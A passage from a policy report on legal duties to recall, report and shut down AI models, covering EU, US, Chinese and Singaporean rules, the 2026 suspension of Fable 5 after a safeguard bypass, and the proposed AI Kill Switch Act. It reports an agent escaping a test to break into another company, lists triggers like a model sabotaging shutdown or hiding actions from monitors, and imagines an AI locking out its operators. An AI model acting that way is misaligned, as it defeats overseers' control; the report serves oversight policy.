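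The directive gives companies several reasons to keep records and repair faults. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect was caused by a software update under its control or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. People can generally bring claims for ten years after a product goes on sale, or 25 for some injuries that emerge slowly, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might struggle to defend itself.

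A court may also consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, though a recall doesn't prove a defect by itself. This could make some companies hesitate to recall a version, but a company that left a dangerous version running would face more claims, and its delay would be hard to defend.

### The United States

US federal law imposes no general duty to recall an AI model. Recall laws for cars, medical devices and other products can apply to a model that is part of such a product, but they do not cover an agent that pays invoices or writes software. States have focused on reporting.

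California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

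The Institute for Law & AI also finds this definition too narrow. The theft of a model's parameters and the loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. A third category covers catastrophic harm, which requires 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore escape its test environment and attack another company without triggering a report.

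The report can also be very short. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer need only state when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the company was using the model internally, and add a brief plain-language description. A regulator might learn that a model had caused harm but not which version, or who else was running it. The institute recommends requiring reports of autonomous cyberattacks even if they cause no harm, giving the state power to investigate, and making developers keep evidence for five years. California's Executive Order N-9-26 has told state agencies to recommend changes to the definition.

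New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. California's deadline could fall more than a week later. Illinois has added outside audits of large frontier developers, which could reveal before an emergency that a company's method of stopping a model doesn't work. None of the three states imposes a general duty to recall a faulty model.

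The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models in individual cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data the company had illegally collected from children.

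Those orders dealt with how the companies had obtained their data, not with how the models behaved. The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was closer to a recall of a faulty product. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using such systems for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

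The FTC could take similar action against the maker of an agent if the maker had deceived customers or treated them unfairly. But the FTC must first investigate, and then either negotiate a settlement or win a case, which can take years. A deletion order therefore can't replace an emergency recall. Deletion can also destroy evidence that investigators still need.

### China and Singapore

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. China's interim measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If a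 user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end their access, and keep records.

Unlike California's, these duties require the provider to repair the cause in the model as well as report the result. But they concern illegal content and illegal use, and sending a payment to the wrong account is neither, so they would not obviously cover version 13. China's Cybersecurity Law is more relevant to a flaw like the hidden-text weakness in version 12, because it requires suppliers of network products to fix security flaws immediately, tell users and report to the authorities. Neither law creates a general recall procedure for AI models that would notify everyone who holds a copy and count completed removals.

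Singapore's official guidance on agents, the IMDA framework, is voluntary and sets no deadline for reports or recalls. Organisations that use agents remain responsible for them under existing law, so a Singaporean customer couldn't avoid paying a supplier by blaming version 13 of the agent.

### Duties and deadlines

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
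| Keep logs (EU AI Act) | Use of a high-risk system | Keep for at least six months | Providers and deployers, for logs they control | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Report a serious incident (EU AI Act) | Likely link between a high-risk system and the harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Providers, or deployers that can't reach them | 2 August 2026, but probably no effect until the high-risk rules apply |
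| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (EU AI Act) | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Immediately | Providers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Obey a market authority's order (EU AI Act) | System presents a risk and breaks the Act | At most 15 working days | The company the authority names | 2 August 2026 |
| Report a model incident (EU AI Act) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
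| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (EU AI Act) | Request from the Commission | None in the article | Model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Report a security problem (Cyber Resilience Act) | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 |
| Correct, withdraw or recall (Cyber Resilience Act) | Product breaks security requirements | Immediately | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
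| Report a data breach (EU and UK) | Breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Organisations that decide how to use the data | Already in force |
| Pay compensation (Product Liability Directive) | Defect causes injury or other covered damage | Claim within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
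| Report an incident (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| Report an incident (New York) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Stop, remove, correct and report (China) | Illegal content from a generative AI service | Promptly | Providers of public services | 15 August 2023 |

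## Respond to a government order to shut a model down

Congress has passed no law for shutting down a dangerous AI model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. Its order cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models in one evening. Lawmakers have since proposed powers designed for shutting down dangerous models.

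### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

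The Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21pm Eastern Time. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on Saturday that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

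The order was meant for only some users, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic didn't have the records to separate those users from the rest, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone late on Friday, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its other models stayed available.

Mythos 5 came back first, after the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, probably because a short list of known organisations is easier to check than the general public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there too.

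Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. If the invoice agent had depended on it, about 380,000 payments would have had to be sent another way. Probably few businesses were in that position, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have been far more disruptive.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

Both sides agree that somebody found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how dangerous the workaround was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

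David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown the administration a way to bypass the model's safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the export controls a last resort.

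Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and said the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

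Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), confirms that the report came from Amazon researchers. It also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement did not mention. This gives some support to Sacks's description, because working attack code is more dangerous than a list of flaws. But Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

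Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a large stake in the result. If the comparison is right, the bypass defeated a safeguard without giving an attacker anything new. The government could still reasonably worry that the same method might later uncover something worse. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would let through only low-risk work.

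The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic refused an earlier request. Its 12 June statement doesn't mention one. Rozenshtein also describes reasons to suspect a political motive behind the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, the defence secretary celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But a credible source had given the government a demonstration involving this particular model, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

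### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

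The name "Fable 5" stayed the same, but the new filter made it a new version under the definition this report uses for agents. An agent that worked on 11 June might have had some of its requests blocked on 1 July. A customer would have needed to record the date or the filter's version to explain why.

The government also obtained promises about future conduct. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also describes security commitments.

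Anthropic published its own list of promises. It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The promises don't cover what evidence the government would need before ordering another shutdown.

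### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which makes a licence requirement take effect immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

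Whether the order was lawful depends on what the department claimed to control. There are at least three possibilities:

- **The model's parameters.** These are the most natural fit, because anyone who has them can run the model. But a user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, while the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the parameters would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.
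- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool could qualify. To justify banning all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers.
- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but it is the hardest to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet.

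In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote use. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims. Anthropic complied while disputing the order, and the controls lasted only 18 days, so the episode didn't settle the question.

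Anthropic said it supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process set in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the letter arrived. His proposal included outside assessment of the risk and protection against political favouritism.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a model shut down. The Secretary would act through CISA, the cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

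The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

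These thresholds would leave out the invoice company but probably cover the developer of its model. The invoice company's 400 customers would have to pay an average of $1.25 million a year each for it to qualify. The thresholds would also leave out a new developer with a very capable first model and no sales in the previous year. Because the $100 million figure depends on current prices, a system could drop out of the definition as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, which could fix both problems.

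Each covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the model from producing answers.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill also requires the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. *Deployment Corrections* describes similar graduated responses. But the Secretary only has to consider these measures, so a company could meet the four requirements without being able to roll back any version.

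An order would be possible only after a "covered incident", which means one of the following, outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down.
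- The system escapes control by pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own parameters.

These triggers set very different standards. At $20,000 a day, version 13 would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to cause $100 million in damage. The concealment trigger has no minimum harm, so the Secretary could issue an order if an agent hid one trivial action from its monitor. The main restraint would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

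The bill also requires that an incident has already happened, not just that there is a credible risk of one, so it poorly fits the case its sponsors use to justify it. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they say the government "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the bill addresses this problem. But the Amazon researchers had tricked a model into doing something for them. The model hadn't resisted a shutdown, pursued a goal of its own or caused any known damage, so the Secretary would probably have had no power to act. That would have left the Commerce Department with export controls, which the bill doesn't limit.

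### Preservation, appeals and fines

A company that receives an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's parameters and telemetry (its operating records), warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check, by audit or inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

Keeping the parameters preserves evidence that a deletion order would destroy, but the parameters alone may not be enough to reproduce a fault. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model, so an investigator who had only the parameters couldn't tell which product had the fault. A company should keep every part listed in the manifest, whether or not the law requires it.

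The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. If the June order had followed this timetable, Anthropic might have waited until 19 June for the Secretary's answer. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for an order.

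Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its systems, so the higher fine would be ruinous. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue.

One clause could weaken these penalties by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company received a shutdown order and found that its stop function didn't work, a literal reading of the clause would give it 30 days to repair the function without penalty. Requiring companies to test the function regularly, with an outside observer, would expose such defects before an emergency.

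### An agent that escapes from a test

The sponsors' other example is OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover this case, because it excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

The exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding their actions or resisting shutdown. If each time they succeeded counted as an incident, companies would have to report hundreds of harmless experiments, and some would test less.

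The exclusion is harder to apply when an agent leaves the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion should stop applying once an agent is inside another company's production systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were still working on the test they had been given. The whole break-in would then be exempt because it began as an evaluation.

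Even without the exclusion, the break-in might not count as a loss of control. The bill's definition depends on whether the system pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI had told its agents to do well in the test, and they attacked Hugging Face to do so. A lawyer could argue that only the method was unintended.

It is probably less of an obstacle that the main model was unreleased. Under the bill's text, a company must offer systems to outsiders to be covered, but a covered system only has to have cost enough to develop. Broadband Breakfast instead reports that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. OpenAI could qualify through its public products, and an order might then also apply to an expensive research model.

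The gap may exist because the bill was drafted before OpenAI told the public about the break-in. The version on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days earlier. Congress could close the gap by ending the exclusion once a system reaches any computer its testers weren't authorised to use.

### Other proposals in Congress and California

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

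| Proposal | Main measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders from Homeland Security after an incident | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | National standards to identify, monitor and shut down agents in government and company networks | Introduced in September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety plans, incident reports and emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline released on 19 November 2026 |
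| FRONTIER Act | Oversight of frontier developers, including audits and incident reports | Introduced; text of the November revision not published by 26 November |
| California's recommendations | State standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown orders | Published in November 2026; not binding |

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, focuses on the networks where agents work, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). It is therefore more relevant to the invoice company's customers than a bill about the largest developers. A customer could use the Act's standards to find a misbehaving agent on its own network, whoever made the model.

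As outlined, the SAFE AI Act would allow intervention when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the summaries of this proposal and California's don't specify what evidence would meet the standard. The AI Kill Switch Act has a more precise list of incidents, but that list could leave out the next emergency.

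In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order gave the state no power to shut anything down.

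Newsom presented the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. The state would set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could itself shut down a dangerous system that a company refused to contain, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. All of this requires legislation, which lawmakers can propose from 7 December.

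### Objections to a government shutdown power

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. The Fable 5 case gives this objection some weight, since an unexplained letter disabled a product used around the world. But it also shows that the government can act without a new law. A law with public criteria and a right of appeal would be an improvement, provided it also stopped officials from using export controls to avoid those criteria.

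Thierer also expects companies to do just enough to satisfy the rules, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". That could happen if a company only had to say it had a stop function, but it would be less likely if the company had to demonstrate the function to outsiders, as California recommends.

Attackers might also try to take over the kill switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the bill, companies would carry out shutdown orders themselves, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to their servers. An attacker could still forge an order or break into a company's shutdown system. The company can guard against forged orders by calling the agency on a number it already has, and against intruders by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown.

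A switch might also fail when it is most needed. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal order would then be useless unless the company could cut the power or the network without using those servers. Some existing products work from outside the agent. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Salesforce claims the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it.

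Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. This would work even if a developer refused to cooperate. But whoever controlled the licences could stop every chip that used them, so the worry about attackers would be much more serious than with an order that companies carry out themselves.

A sudden shutdown could hurt hospitals, banks and power companies. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup. It doesn't require a finding about disruption before each order. Requiring one would slow an emergency order slightly, but officials could prepare much of the information in advance by asking developers which critical services use each model.

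Open-weight models are the hardest to shut down. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes that a dangerous capability may already be in circulation before a government orders a halt. An order could stop hosted access and further downloads, but not the use of copies people already have. The bill also covers only companies that offer a system as a service or through similar means, so it could miss a company that only publishes the parameters. The Secretary could consider how a model is released when updating the definitions, but the most important decision for these models is whether to publish them at all.

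### Notice, evidence and the choice of remedy

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it is still unclear who should order a shutdown, what it should cover and when it is justified. California's recommendations go furthest towards answering these questions. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, to order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and end the order once the danger had passed. The order would apply immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards, the state would have to investigate and publish updated guidance based on what it had learned.

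Applying the "compelling evidence" standard still requires a method for judging technical claims. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting one for bypasses of a model's safeguards. Their method would score each bypass on four things: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

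On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique exposed only routine tasks. It might score higher on ease, since it mostly involved asking the model to fix some code. Sacks's "cyber weapon" would score high on what it adds. Independent testers could check that score in a day or two by giving the same code to other models. The testers shouldn't work for the companies drafting the scale, because those companies also sell models it would apply to.

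With such evidence, the government could have chosen a narrower remedy. Fable 5 already had classifiers that identified cybersecurity requests, so the government could have ordered Anthropic to block all such requests until it had repaired the weakness. People using the model to write letters or analyse sales would have noticed no change. The block would have protected the public only if the classifiers could recognise requests that used the bypass, so testers would have had to check that first.

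A good order would also identify the exact version it covers. An order that names only "Fable 5" doesn't make clear whether a copy with a new filter is still forbidden. If the order gave the hash of the version's manifest, the company could tell exactly what to stop, and officials could check a replacement before allowing it to run. The order would also have to cover close copies, because otherwise a company could avoid it by making a trivial change to the prompt, such as moving a comma.

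### Preparing for an order against a supplier

The invoice company is unlikely to receive a shutdown order itself. It is more likely to discover, perhaps on a Friday evening, that its model has stopped responding. Returning to version 12 wouldn't help, because it uses the same model. Paying every invoice by hand would take about 208 clerks, ten times as many as covering for version 13 alone.

The company therefore needs a version of the agent that runs on a different model and has already passed its tests. In June, customers of Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 because the order covered only two of Anthropic's models. An order covering all of a developer's models would make that kind of fallback unavailable, so a backup model from a second developer is safer. The company would have to rerun its test invoices on the backup whenever the prompt or tools changed, since instructions written for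 one model may work badly with another.

The company's contract with the model developer should require immediate notice of any order and a copy of the parts that affect customers. If the order covers only some users, as the June letter did, the company may be able to keep serving the rest by showing who its customers are. It should ask the developer beforehand what proof would be enough. Collecting 400 companies' details is manageable, but checking the nationality of every employee who uses the agent would be slow and intrusive, and might be unlawful in some countries.
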